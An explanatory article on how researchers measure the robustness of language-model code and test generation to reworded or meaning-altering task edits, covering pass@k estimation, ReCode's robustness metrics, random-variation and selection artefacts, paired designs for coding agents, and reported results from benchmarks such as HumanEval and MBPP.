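# How well model-generated code and tests hold up when the task is reworded or altered

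## What does it mean to change a task without changing its meaning?

Large language models can turn a written description of a task into a working program, and they can write tests for a program that already exists. Researchers usually measure these skills on a fixed set of tasks, each worded in only one way. Users word their requests in many ways, and they often want something that resembles a textbook exercise but differs in one detail.

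*Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026), a study of how models reason while they write code, defines robustness as correct and consistent behaviour under inputs that mean the same thing but look different. This definition covers rewording but not edits that change the task and should therefore change the answer. A model that ignored small edits would look robust to rewording but fail every task that such an edit altered, so an experimenter needs both kinds of edit and has to know which is which.

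These changes don't require an attacker. In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) distinguish adversarial robustness, where someone crafts an input to make the model fail, from operational robustness, where conditions vary in ordinary use. For ordinary use, they ask whether replacing a single word with its synonym can lead to a completely different program.

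### Writing code and writing tests

Take a small task: "count the words with at least n letters". When the job is to write code, the model receives that sentence, usually with a function name to use and sometimes an example, and has to produce something like this Python function:

```python
def count_words(words, n):
    return sum(len(w) >= n for w in words)
```

Called with the list `["cat", "horse"]` and n = 3, the function returns 2, because "cat" has exactly three letters and three is enough.

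Researchers decide whether a generated function is correct by running it against reference tests, which are fixed checks written beforehand. One test might require the call above to return 2, and the function must pass them all. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argue in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that the simpler method of comparing the function's text with a reference solution cannot work, because a great many different programs do the same job. In their data, wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones on a standard measure of text similarity to the reference solution.

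The pass rate of generated code is the share of problems that the model solves. With one attempt per problem, it is called pass@1. More generally, pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts passes every reference test. The result depends heavily on k. Codex, the OpenAI model that Chen and colleagues introduced, solved 28.8% of their problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred.

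When the task is to write tests, the model receives a finished program, and researchers run the model's tests on it. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, for instance, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) prompt models to write a passing, high-coverage set of tests based entirely on the code they are given. "Pass rate" here means the share of generated tests that pass. A low pass rate means that the model wrote many wrong expectations about a program it could read in full, whereas in code writing it means that the model wrote many wrong programs.

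A high test pass rate is also easy to get with trivial tests. The check that `count_words([], 3)` returns 0 will pass, but it shows almost nothing about how the function handles a three-letter word. Researchers therefore also report coverage, the share of the program's lines or decision branches that the tests execute.

In test generation, a model usually has no written description of what the program should do, so the program itself is the only specification. If the program contains a mistake, a test that expects the mistaken behavior passes, and one that expects what the programmer intended fails. A human tester who had the requirements could report a bug. Haroon and colleagues deliberately withhold any requirements, so the code counts as correct by definition.

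One exception is a task in *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of programming-contest problems. The model gets the problem statement and one input, but no program, and has to predict the correct output. Predicting the output is the hard part of writing a test, and here the model has to do it from the description alone.

### Where the tasks come from

A handful of public collections supply most of the material. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released, contains 164 hand-written Python problems, each with a function name, a short description inside the function (a "docstring") and an average of 7.7 tests. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 short, entry-level Python tasks that crowdworkers wrote, each with three tests. LiveCodeBench contains contest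 problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and CodeForces (511 in its May 2024 version), each with its release date so that evaluators can pick problems newer than a model's training data. CodeNet (Puri, Kung and colleagues, 2021) contains almost 14 million correct and incorrect programs, in 55 programming languages, that people submitted to 4,053 online exercises. Haroon and colleagues took their Java and Python programs from it.

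The tasks in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) are much larger. It collects 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 popular Python projects, along with each project's code. The model has to edit the code so that tests that failed before the fix now pass and tests of existing functions still pass. This is still code writing, but the specification is a report averaging 195 words plus a codebase averaging 438,000 lines. Newer work often uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these tasks that humans have validated, and SWE-bench Pro, a related set of 731 tasks.

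### Edits that keep the meaning and edits that change it

Here is the small task again in three wordings, with the correct result for `["cat", "horse"]` and n = 3.

| Wording | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Count the words with at least n letters | 2 |
| Return how many words are n letters long or longer | 2 |
| Count the words with more than n letters | 1 |

The second wording is a semantic-preserving change because it changes the text but not the required behaviour. "More than" is a semantic-altering change, a small edit that leaves the task looking familiar but makes a different program correct. Researchers can keep the reference tests as they are when they only reword a description, but they have to correct the expected results when they change the required behaviour.

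In test generation the same edits apply to the program. Replacing `>=` with `>` turns the original function into the altered one. Now suppose that a model, shown the altered function, writes this test:

```python
assert count_words(["cat", "horse"], 3) == 2
```

The test is correct for the original function but wrong for the altered one, which returns 1. Anyone who expects the familiar version of the exercise could reasonably write this test.

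The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it changes the meaning. Replacing `>=` with `>` removes one character but changes the meaning, while a paraphrase can replace a whole sentence and preserve it. In Haroon and colleagues' experiments, edits that altered the meaning touched an average of 1.0 line per program, and edits that preserved it touched 2.4. The altering edits were all on the scale of a character or a word: a loop that stops one step early, "and" changed to "or", plus changed to minus, two arguments swapped, or a variable put to a different use.

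Preserving edits come in more varieties. Each of the following leaves the correct result for "cat" and "horse" at 2.

| Kind of edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Typo | "count the wrods with at leats n letters" |
| Synonym | "tally the words with at least n letters" |
| Paraphrase | "return how many words are n letters long or longer" |
| Story framing | "A sign painter charges extra for any word of n letters or more. How many words on this order cost extra?" |
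| Renamed function | `count_words` becomes `countWords` |
| Equivalent control flow | a `for` loop over the words becomes a `while` loop |
| Dead code | a block under `if False:`, which never runs |
| Misleading comment | `# counts words shorter than n`, above the unchanged line |

*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) is the largest early catalogue of such edits, with more than 30 automatic transformations of descriptions, function names, code and layout. Its paraphrases, for example, come from machine translation into German and back. Even automatic typos need some care, because shuffling characters in "Create a list a[][]" can damage the notation. Wang and colleagues therefore exempt variable, function and type names from edits to the description. When they rename a function on purpose, they change every mention of it in the prompt.

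Austin and colleagues note that contest problems are often written in a style that hides the underlying algorithm, and they conjecture that this is why the models of 2021 did so badly on them. For that reason, they wrote MBPP in plain, literal language. If they are right, a story version of the word-counting task has the same meaning but is harder, because the reader must first work out what the task is. A lower pass rate on it could reflect that extra work as much as brittleness about wording.

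*A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses 14 code edits on whole repositories. Some imitate routine changes a developer might make, such as swapping the two branches of an if-statement. Others are meant to stress the system, such as adding dead methods named after terms in the bug report, which appear as decoys when a model searches the code for those terms.

### When no single right answer is left

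Removing information from a task is different from rewording it. If the original request is shortened to "Count the long words", nobody can tell whether to count "cat". Contradiction has a similar effect. If the description says "at least n letters" but the attached example gives 1 for "cat" and "horse", either the description or the example is wrong, and the model can't tell which.

In these cases, whether a reply passes the reference tests depends on which reading of the task the tests' author had in mind. The best reply might be a question to the user, which would always fail the tests. A fall in the pass rate after such an edit is therefore not comparable to a fall after a paraphrase.

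Some standard benchmark problems were ambiguous before anyone edited them. Austin and colleagues found MBPP tasks such as "count the number of squares in a rectangle", which doesn't specify which squares to count. They reviewed part of the collection by hand and kept 426 problems with a standard function signature, an unambiguous description and tests that matched it. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, the score rose from 63% before editing to 79% after. Because the editing also changed signatures and tests, the 16-point gain cannot all be attributed to clearer wording.

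Misleading comments are a borderline case. Haroon and colleagues class them as meaning-preserving, which is correct for execution, because the computer skips comments. But the model's input includes the comments, so the specification it receives now contradicts itself. The task still has a single right answer only because the code alone determines what the program does when it runs.

### How researchers check that the meaning survived

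Researchers can check whether edited text keeps its meaning by asking people. Wang and colleagues showed each of 150 pairs of original and edited prompts to five annotators experienced in Python, who rated the meaning as totally changed, slightly changed or exactly preserved. At least three of the five chose "exactly preserved" for 90% of the pairs, which the paper's abstract gives as "over 90%". The annotators agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.66 for HumanEval and 0.46 for MBPP, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

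This leaves up to a tenth of the prompts in doubt. In one of ReCode's own examples, synonym substitution changes an MBPP task about words "at least 4 characters long in a string" into "find all words which equal at least 4 character long in a chain". A programmer would probably guess the intention, but "equal" suggests exactly four characters and "at least" suggests four or more, a difference that would change the task. A model that fails on this prompt has not shown much of a weakness. The annotators also found the edited prompts less natural than the originals, with average scores of 0.75 to 0.80 against 0.92, mostly because of the typos.

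For code, Mahmud and colleagues give a strict definition. A transformation is semantics-preserving if, on every possible input, the new program returns the same value or raises the same error as the old one, has the same visible effects, and halts whenever the old one halts. Nobody can run a program on every possible input, and no general procedure can decide whether any two programs behave alike, so researchers use existing test suites instead. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 edits, one at a time, wherever it would fit in three large Python projects. They ran nearly 43,000 tests after each edit, and every test kept its outcome. They then relied on this result for their other repositories, though they say it is "not a proof of equivalence".

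For example, suppose the word-counting function's test suite contains only the list `["horse"]` with n = 3. Both `>=` and `>` return 1, so the altered program passes and is accepted as a harmless rewrite. Real test suites have such gaps. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (2024), HumanEval+, an extension of HumanEval with 80 times as many tests, showed that the original tests had often overstated the models' performance. Jain and colleagues put the resulting drop in scores at up to 8%.

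Haroon and colleagues also rerun the original tests after each edit meant to preserve behaviour, and require all of them to pass. Those tests executed on average 79% of the lines and 76% of the branches, so they would miss a mistake in a branch they never reach. The risk is small for most of the edits, such as adding an empty `else` block, which cannot change what the program does. Adding an unused parameter to a function also leaves the program's output the same, but a test that calls the function directly with the old number of arguments now fails. That edit preserves behaviour only if the function's signature doesn't count as behaviour.

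Altering edits are easier to verify, because one input that gives a different result is enough. For "at least" and "more than", the call with "cat" and "horse" is such an input. The check is still worth making, because an edit meant to alter the task may not do so. Haroon and colleagues include swapping two arguments among their altering edits, but the swap changes nothing in a function that only adds its arguments together.

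## How is robustness to such changes measured?

Researchers measure robustness by comparing a model's results on the original task with its results on the changed one. But language models usually choose their output partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a correct program on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Some common measures do not separate this random variation from the effect of changing the task.

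### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to generate k programs per problem and count the problem as solved if any of them passes. Chen and colleagues point out that this estimate has high variance. They instead generate a larger number n of programs for each problem (200 in their experiments, for k up to 100), count the c programs that pass every reference test, and calculate

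$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

where E stands for the average over all problems. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k programs that contain no correct one. Suppose a model writes 10 programs for the word-counting task and 3 of them are correct. There are 45 ways to pick two programs out of ten, and 21 of those pairs contain only wrong programs, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the plain share of correct programs, which is 30% here.

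Chen and colleagues show that using that 30% to calculate 1 − 0.7² = 51% instead gives a biased estimate. The result is slightly too low because the calculation allows for picking the same program twice.

How much a larger k raises the score depends on the problem. Chen and colleagues give three HumanEval problems that Codex had a 90%, 17% and 0.5% chance of solving in a single attempt, an average of 36%. With 100 independent attempts, Codex would almost certainly solve the two easier problems and would have a 39% chance of solving the hardest, for an average of 80%. Someone would still have to find a correct program among the hundred, and Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best one. Robustness studies mostly report pass@1 because it reflects what a user gets from asking once.

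The formula assumes that the n programs are independent samples for the same prompt and that n is reasonably large relative to k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that use the number of test cases for one program as n, which it calls a category error. Pooling programs from different rewordings would be a similar mistake, and a bad one in robustness studies, because the result would be the chance that at least one of k wordings works. A model that solved only one of five wordings would score 100% at k = 5.

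### ReCode's three measures

For each type of edit, such as synonym substitution, Wang and colleagues create five randomly edited versions of a prompt. They count the model as robust on that problem only if it solves all five.

**Robust Pass** applies the pass@k formula to this stricter count. The model generates n programs for each of the s versions. Wang and colleagues then group the programs, so that the first group holds the first program for every version, and so on. A group counts as correct only if all s programs in it are correct. If rc is the number of correct groups out of n, then

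$$\text{RP}_s@k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-rc}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

When the model writes one program for each version of a problem, the worst-case pass rate is the share of problems it solves in all s versions.

**Robust Drop** is the relative fall from the ordinary pass rate to the worst-case one:

$$\text{RD}_s@k = \frac{\text{pass@}k - \text{RP}_s@k}{\text{pass@}k}$$

**Robust Relative** covers changes of outcome in both directions. For one program per prompt, it is

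$$\text{RR}_s@1 = \frac{RC^{[-]} + RC^{[+]}}{N}$$

Here N is the number of problems. RC[−] is the number the model solved in the original wording but failed in at least one edited version, and RC[+] is the number it failed originally but solved in at least one edited version. Wang and colleagues tentatively argue that RC[+] belongs in the total too, because a model that succeeds only after someone adds a typo isn't robust.

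The three measures can give quite different impressions. CodeGen-16B-mono, an open code model from 2022, solved 50 of the 164 HumanEval problems in their original wording. When Wang and colleagues edited the descriptions, it solved 21 in every version, so its Robust Drop was 58%. Its Robust Relative was 35%, or 58 of the 164 problems. At least 29 of these were problems that it had solved originally and now sometimes failed. The rest, up to 29, were problems that it had failed originally but solved in some edited version, which the Robust Drop doesn't reflect.

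GPT-J, a weaker model, solved 20 problems as originally worded and 6 in every version. Its Robust Drop was worse, at 70%, but its Robust Relative of 11% was the best of the nine models. It failed most problems however they were worded, so few outcomes could change. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting all three measures.

A worst-case score also depends on how many versions of a prompt the model has to solve. When Wang and colleagues raised this number, s, from 1 to 10, the drop kept growing but began to level off. They chose five as a compromise, since the computation required rises in proportion to s. The scores above are stricter than a test of five versions, because they combine ten types of edit to the description and the model had to solve all five versions for each type, or 50 prompts per problem. Robust Drop scores are therefore not comparable between studies that used different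 numbers of versions or edit types.

All three measures suit edits that preserve the meaning. When an edit changes the task, the pass rate may fall only because the new task is harder. The Memorization Risk Index, a measure for altered tasks, therefore combines the fall in pass rate with how closely the model's program resembles the original solution.

### Average case and worst case

If a model solves any wording of any problem with probability 0.9, independently each time, rewording has no effect on it. It solves 90% of both the original and the reworded prompts. But the chance that it solves all five rewordings of a problem is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so its Robust Drop is (0.90 − 0.59)/0.90, or 34%. Its Robust Relative is 47%. With ten rewordings, its worst-case pass rate would be 35% and its Robust Drop 61%.

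An average-case measure gives zero for this model. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, use one called Relative Degradation:

$$\frac{P_0 - P_1}{P_0}$$

Here P₀ is the model's pass@k on the original prompts and P₁ is its pass@k on the edited ones.

The formula looks almost identical to Robust Drop's, but it uses the ordinary pass rate on the edited prompts instead of the worst-case rate. A value of 0 means no loss and 1 means complete failure. The value is negative if the model does better on the edited prompts.

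The average is the right measure of how often a user with one arbitrary wording will get a correct program. A company that expects a million requests can use it to estimate how many will fail. The worst case matters when the result must not depend on the wording, for instance when several people will describe the same task in their own words and all of them must get working code. An unreliable model will fail to meet that requirement even if wording makes no difference.

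Relative measures also don't show the original pass rate. Falls from 80% to 72% and from 20% to 12% are both 8 percentage points, or 8 extra failures per hundred tasks. The relative drop, which is the share of original successes lost after the edit, is 10% in the first case and 40% in the second. Readers need the original pass rate to convert between the two measures.

In *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025) use ReCode's measures and add a "partial-case" score, a compromise between average and worst case that requires the model to solve at least three of the five versions of a problem. This rule raises the score on any problem that a model usually solves, even if the edits don't help. The imaginary model with a 0.9 chance per attempt would solve at least three out of five 99% of the time, so it would appear to improve from 90%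 to 99% when its prompts were edited. Rabbi and colleagues find slight improvements of this kind for Java and suggest that changing the description can sometimes help the model. That may be true, but the scoring rule could also produce such improvements.

### How random variation imitates fragility

The table compares three hypothetical models with the same average to show which differences between models a worst-case score reflects and which it misses. The last column gives the result of running the original prompt five times unchanged.

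| Model | Average over five rewordings | Solves all five rewordings | Solves the original five times out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic: a 0.9 chance on every attempt | 90% | 59% | 59% |
| Steady: always solves 90% of the problems, never the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Wording-sensitive: always solves the original, but on half the problems one of the five rewordings always fails | 90% | 50% | 100% |

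The erratic model and the wording-sensitive one have similar worst-case pass rates, 59% and 50%, but repeating the original prompt shows how they differ. The erratic model's worst-case rate is just as low over five identical prompts, so the wording doesn't cause its failures. The wording-sensitive model's rate is 50 points lower on reworded prompts than on repeats of the original.

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem differently, by using greedy decoding. The model always picks the most probable next piece of text, so in principle it writes the same program every time it sees the same prompt. This removes sampling luck from the score but doesn't show how much the edit changed the model's chance of solving the problem. If a model would solve a problem 55% of the time under normal sampling, a trivial edit could change its greedy answer from right to wrong while shifting that chance by only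 a few percentage points.

The study by Rabbi and colleagues shows how easily randomness can still affect robustness scores. Some of their edits, such as changing a one-word function name, allow so little variation that for some problems all five prompts were identical. Rabbi and colleagues describe their scoring as greedy, but they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0.2, and they note that identical prompts can still produce varied outputs at a non-zero temperature. They conclude that the duplicates don't affect their robustness results. But when all five prompts are the same, solving "all five rewordings" means solving one prompt five times, and any failure among them is due to chance.

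### The selection effect

Luck also affects which tasks are included, because researchers usually find the tasks a model can do by having it try each one once and keeping those it solves. Testing robustness only on such tasks seems sensible, since a model can't lose an ability it never had.

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of succeeding on each of 100 programs every time it runs. It succeeds on about 80 in the first run, and the researchers keep only those, so their baseline pass rate is 100%. If they run the model again on those 80 programs without changing them, it succeeds on about 64, and the pass rate falls to 80%.

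The size of this artefact depends on how the model's chance of success varies between programs. If p is that chance for a given program, the expected success rate on an unchanged rerun is the average of p² divided by the average of p. When every program has a chance of 80%, this gives 0.64/0.80 = 80%. When half the programs have a chance of 100% and the other half 60%, the average is still 80%, but the rerun gives 0.68/0.80 = 85%. If the model always succeeds on 80% of the programs and never on the others, the rerun gives 100%. The average success rate alone is therefore not enough to correct for the artefact.

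For each model, Haroon and colleagues keep generating tests until they have 100 programs on which every generated test passes, 25 from each of four size bands. They argue that any later fall in performance is then directly attributable to their edits. The filter excludes programs that the model cannot test at all, but it also excludes unlucky attempts on programs that the model can usually test. Attempts after the edit are not filtered, so part of the fall may be due to chance.

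How much this matters depends on whether tests fail independently or together. The suites had about 13 tests on average. If each test passed independently 98% of the time, all 13 would pass 77% of the time. An unchanged rerun would then lower the share of perfect suites from 100% to 77%, but the share of passing tests only to 98%. If instead the model misread the program one time in five and got every test wrong when it did, both shares would fall to 80%. Either pattern is possible, and it would take data to tell which one applies.

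Measuring the effect of an edit requires a control, in which researchers give the model the original program or prompt again in a fresh session and score the new output exactly as they score the output for the edited version. The effect of the edit is the difference between the two scores. For a worst-case score, the control needs as many repeats of the original as there are rewordings.

### The paired design for coding agents

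Mahmud and colleagues build this control into their experiment. They study coding agents, models that use additional software to search files, run commands and edit code over many steps. A run is one attempt at a repository issue, and the resolve rate is the share of runs whose edits pass all the required tests. Agents are expensive to run and behave differently from run to run (all the models ran at temperature 1.0), so the design must get a lot of information from few runs.

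For each of 54 issues, Mahmud and colleagues run the agent 20 times on the original repository. They then create 20 variants of the repository, each with three randomly chosen types of harmless edit applied in random places, and run the agent once on each. Every run starts in a new, isolated environment. The degradation for an issue is its resolve rate on the original minus its resolve rate on the variants. Comparing each issue with itself prevents differences in difficulty between issues from distorting the result. They selected issues that one of their models, Claude Opus 4.5, had already solved, but luck in the selection doesn't inflate the baseline because they measured it again with 20 new runs.

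Mahmud and colleagues show that running the agent once on each variant is the most efficient way to estimate its average success rate, even though a single failure could be bad luck. Results differ because some variants are harder than others and because the agent's behaviour varies even on a fixed variant. Let p be the agent's chance of resolving a given variant. Then σ² is the variance of p across variants, and ν is the average of p(1 − p), the run-to-run noise on a fixed variant.

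Say there are N variants with K runs on each, so that the total number of runs is R = NK. The success rate measured on one variant has a variance of σ² + ν/K, because repeated runs reduce the agent's noise but don't make the variant any more typical. Averaging over N independent variants divides this by N. Replacing N with R/K then gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{K\sigma^2 + \nu}{R}$$

where μ̂ is the estimated average resolve rate on the variants. For a fixed budget R, this grows with K whenever variants differ in difficulty, so K = 1 is best. The estimate is also unbiased for any K, since a single run is already right on average.

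For example, suppose the agent resolves half of the possible variants with probability 0.9 each and the other half with probability 0.5 each. Then σ² is 0.04 and ν is 0.17. Here is what different ways of allocating 20 runs would give.

| Split of 20 runs | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 variants, 1 run each | 0.0105 | 10 points |
| 4 variants, 5 runs each | 0.0185 | 14 points |
| 1 variant, 20 runs | 0.0485 | 22 points |

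Running each variant only once is efficient, but it cannot show how consistent the agent is. If the agent resolves 14 of 20 variants, it might always resolve those 14 and never the other 6, or it might have a 70% chance on each of the 20. The two cases look the same when K = 1, because σ² and ν always add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the true average resolve rate. To get a worst-case score or find out which edit caused trouble, researchers have to run the same variant more than once.

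Twenty runs per condition are far too few to measure even the change in average resolve rate precisely for a single issue. If the true resolve rate is 80% in both conditions, the difference between two sets of 20 runs has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so a difference would have to reach about 25 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Mahmud and colleagues also give a figure of roughly 25 points for their data. Even when an agent resolves an issue in all 20 original runs and all 20 variant runs, the 95% interval for the difference extends 16 points either way. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way for one issue with an 80% resolve rate would take about 490 runs per condition.

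Comparing results issue by issue can also produce false positives. Mahmud and colleagues made 432 such comparisons, and 14 of the 95% intervals excluded zero. Around 22 could do so by chance if the edits had no effect, so these 14 are weak evidence about the issues concerned.

The average over many issues is much more precise. With 28 issues at an 80% resolve rate, the interval shrinks to about 5 points either way, which is narrow enough to detect the study's larger average drops of up to 6.7 points. Mahmud and colleagues state that their intervals cover variation between runs but not the choice of issues, so a different sample of bugs could give a different average.

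An agent may still fix the bug but need more steps to do it. Resolve rates don't measure this extra work, so Mahmud and colleagues also report the relative change in the number of steps and in cost. Their main comparison includes only successful runs, because long failed runs could otherwise account for the increase.

### Measuring a test suite

Model-written tests have no single measure equivalent to pass@1. Their pass rate depends on how a study counts tests that don't run. Haroon and colleagues give the model a second try if its tests fail to compile, and exclude that version of the program if the second try also fails. If edited programs cause more of these failures than the originals, excluding them makes the drop in the pass rate look smaller than it is.

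Coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, counts either lines or branches. The word-counting function, written out in full, shows the difference:

```python
def count_words(words, n):
    total = 0
    for w in words:
        if len(w) >= n:
            total += 1
    return total
```

A test that calls the function with `["horse"]` and n = 3 executes every line, so line coverage is 100%. But the `if` condition is always true in that test, and full branch coverage also requires a case where it is false, such as the list `["a"]`. For one program that sorts strings by length, Haroon and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 wrote seven passing tests that executed every line but only 81% of the branches.

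Full coverage doesn't mean that the tests would catch a fault. Take these two:

```python
assert count_words(["horse"], 3) == 1
assert count_words(["a"], 3) == 0
```

Together, the two tests execute every line and every branch, but both still pass if a programmer replaces `>=` with `>`, because neither contains a word of exactly three letters. They would have the same coverage even if they never checked the function's result.

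A more direct check is mutation testing, in which researchers plant small faults in a program and count how many make at least one test fail. Haroon and colleagues describe it as a standard way to assess a test suite, but they make the same kind of small edit before asking the model for a completely new suite. A passing test in that suite shows that the model described the edited program's behavior correctly on one input, but not whether the suite would detect another fault.

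Researchers can also compare the test suite for the original program with the suite for the edited one. A matched test appears in both suites, a new test only in the second, and a discarded test only in the first. If the first suite has 10 tests, the second has 12, and 4 match, then 8 tests are new and 6 were discarded. The match rate is 40% of the first suite but 33% of the second, so readers need to know which total the researchers used. Researchers also have to decide what makes two tests the same, since tests with different names may check the same input and tests with the same name may expect different results.

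After a harmless edit, no correct test needs replacing, and after an altering edit, only the expected results that the edit affects need to change. Haroon and colleagues treat a high turnover of tests after harmless edits as a sign of instability. But a model that writes a suite in a fresh session, without the old one, would probably produce some different tests even for an identical program. To attribute the turnover to the edit, researchers need to know how much two suites differ when the program hasn't changed. Replacing a test with an equally good one also does no harm, unless a developer has to review the changes.

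## How much does rewording a problem lower the pass rate of generated code?

For single functions, reported losses from rewording range from zero to more than 90% of the original pass rate. The largest losses come from worst-case scores for 2022 models. When researchers average over rewordings instead, the pass rate usually falls by a few percent of its original value, although the code often changes. One 2025 study reports much larger average losses for one newer model and large gains for others, but its figures contradict each other.

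### Worst-case losses in early models

Wang and colleagues tested nine models from three families, CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J, on HumanEval and MBPP. These models are now outdated for programming, but their mistakes show how small changes to a prompt can lead to wrong code. InCoder-6B correctly wrote a function to "determine whether all the numbers are different from each other". After a round of machine translation changed this to "see if all numbers differ from each other", it wrote a function that returned true when some numbers were the same, even though the unchanged examples in the prompt showed that this was wrong. CodeGen-16B-mono correctly removed the lowercase letters from a string when the function was named `remove_lowercase`, but converted the whole string to lowercase when it was named `removeLowercase`.

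The table gives the average Robust Drop (the relative fall from the ordinary pass rate to the worst-case one) across the nine models.

| Edited part of the prompt | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 61% | 75% |
| Function name | 42% | 47% |
| Code syntax | 73% | 93% |
| Code format | 43% | 46% |

For the last two rows, the prompt also contained the first half of a correct solution, and the edits applied to that half. The syntax edits renamed a variable, swapped the two sides of a comparison, turned a `for` loop into a `while` loop or added code that never runs. The format edits mostly moved blank lines, tabs and line breaks.

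Syntax edits lowered the pass rate the most. Given half the solution, CodeGen-16B-mono completed 90 of the 164 HumanEval problems, but it completed only 26 of them under every syntax edit. The number of versions doesn't explain why syntax edits had the largest effect, because a model had to pass fewer versions for them (six types of edit, five versions each) than for edits to the description (ten types, five versions each).

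Larger models did somewhat better on average. The average worst-case pass rate was 17.4% for the CodeGen-mono model with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and 21.7% for the one with 16 billion. But the improvement wasn't steady. The 6-billion model solved 43 HumanEval problems in their original wording, compared with 38 for the 2-billion model. When Wang and colleagues edited the descriptions, the 6-billion model solved 17 problems in every version, compared with 20 for the 2-billion model.

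### The average effect of a paraphrase

Mastropaolo, Pascarella and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Code Generation Techniques*, studied the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, which ran on Codex at the time. They took 892 Java methods from 33 open-source projects, deleted the body of each one and had Copilot write a new body from a one-sentence description. Then they replaced the description with a paraphrase that one of them had written by hand. Half of the paraphrases changed more than 70% of the words.

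When given the paraphrase, Copilot wrote different code for 408 of the methods (46%), but the pass rate barely changed. Copilot's code passed the tests for 112 methods with the original sentence and for 122 with the paraphrase.

Copilot succeeded on 98 methods with both wordings, on 14 only with the original and on 24 only with the paraphrase. If the two wordings were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 24 would occur by chance about one time in seven, so the paraphrases were not clearly better. The paper's abstract describes the effect on correctness as "±28%". This is the 38 methods that Copilot got right under only one wording, as a share of the 136 it got right under at least one, and not a change in the pass rate.

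Mastropaolo and colleagues ran each description only once in each setting, so some of the 408 changes, and some of the 38 switches, might also have happened if they had given Copilot the original description again.

They also tried two automatic paraphrasers and checked the results by hand. PEGASUS, a language model adapted for paraphrasing, produced 891 new sentences, 225 of which no longer meant the same thing. Translation into French and back did better, changing the meaning in 104 of 792 paraphrases. This matters for every study that relies on automatic rewording, because code that correctly solves the task in a faulty paraphrase can be counted as a failure.

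Replacing single words with synonyms has even less effect. Shirafuji, Watanobe and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems*, suspected that Codex depended on particular familiar words, but found no sign of this. They tested six synonym pairs, for example replacing "print" with "output", "calculate" with "compute" and "ascending" with "increasing", and had Codex write 100 programs per problem before and after each replacement. The average solve rate changed by between −1.5 and +2.5 percentage points, depending on the pair, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Each replacement applied to only 2 to 12 problems, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

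### Everyday mistakes and variations

Researchers can automate many of the edits in these experiments, but users don't necessarily make them. *NLPerturbator* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore began with a survey, in which 52 people from industry and research who had used language models to write code judged which of 25 kinds of variation really occur. The study kept 18. Nearly everyone recognised synonyms, but most respondents rejected random characters in the middle of a word and words with all their letters scrambled, both of which earlier robustness tests had used.

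Chen and colleagues then applied the 18 kinds of edit, and three combinations of them, to HumanEval and to 427 MBPP problems. They inspected every edited prompt and rewrote the faulty ones. Synonym edits needed the most repair, as only 21% of those the automatic tool made to HumanEval looked natural. In a problem about odd numbers, for example, it replaced "odd" with "queer". Six open models wrote 15 programs for each prompt.

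Averaged over all six models and all the edits, the pass rate fell from 31.8% to 30.9% on HumanEval and from 47.1% to 46.2% on MBPP. That is about one extra failure per hundred tasks, or a relative loss of 2% to 3%. Every model lost a little on both benchmarks, so the effect is probably real.

The abstract gives larger numbers, "up to 21.2%, and 4.8% to 6.1% on average". These are relative losses from one kind of edit, which turns an instruction into a question such as "Can you write a Python function...?" It was the most harmful edit on average for MBPP and among the worst for HumanEval. The 21.2% loss is InCoder's alone, whose pass rate on MBPP fell from 19.7% to 15.6%. After a person corrected the synonym edits, the six models' pass rates averaged about 31% and 46%. The paper's row of averages shows 18.3% and 27.7% for synonyms, but these must be misprints, because every model's score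 with synonyms is close to its original score.

Averages are better evidence of the effect of rewording than individual failures, which can look much more alarming. For example, StarCoder solved a HumanEval problem that asks how many distinct characters a string contains "regardless of case". When the prompt accidentally repeated the word "it", StarCoder wrote a program that treated "x" and "X" as different characters, even though an example in the same prompt gives 3 as the answer for "xyzXYZ". StarCoder generated 15 programs per prompt, with some randomness in each, so one success and one failure prove little about the effect of repeating "it".

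### Layout and variable names

Shirafuji and colleagues found much larger effects when they changed a problem's layout. They took 40 beginners' problems from Aizu Online Judge, a Japanese programming site, and presented each in five layouts with the same content, ranging from the site's raw HTML to structured Markdown. Each of four models wrote 100 programs for every problem in every layout.

| Model | Worst layout | Best layout |
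|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| Codex | 30.9% | 39.9% |
| InstructGPT | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| ChatGPT | 88.6% | 90.1% |

Codex did worst on the raw HTML and best on the Markdown. InstructGPT and ChatGPT did slightly better on the raw HTML than on any other version, so tidy formatting doesn't help every model.

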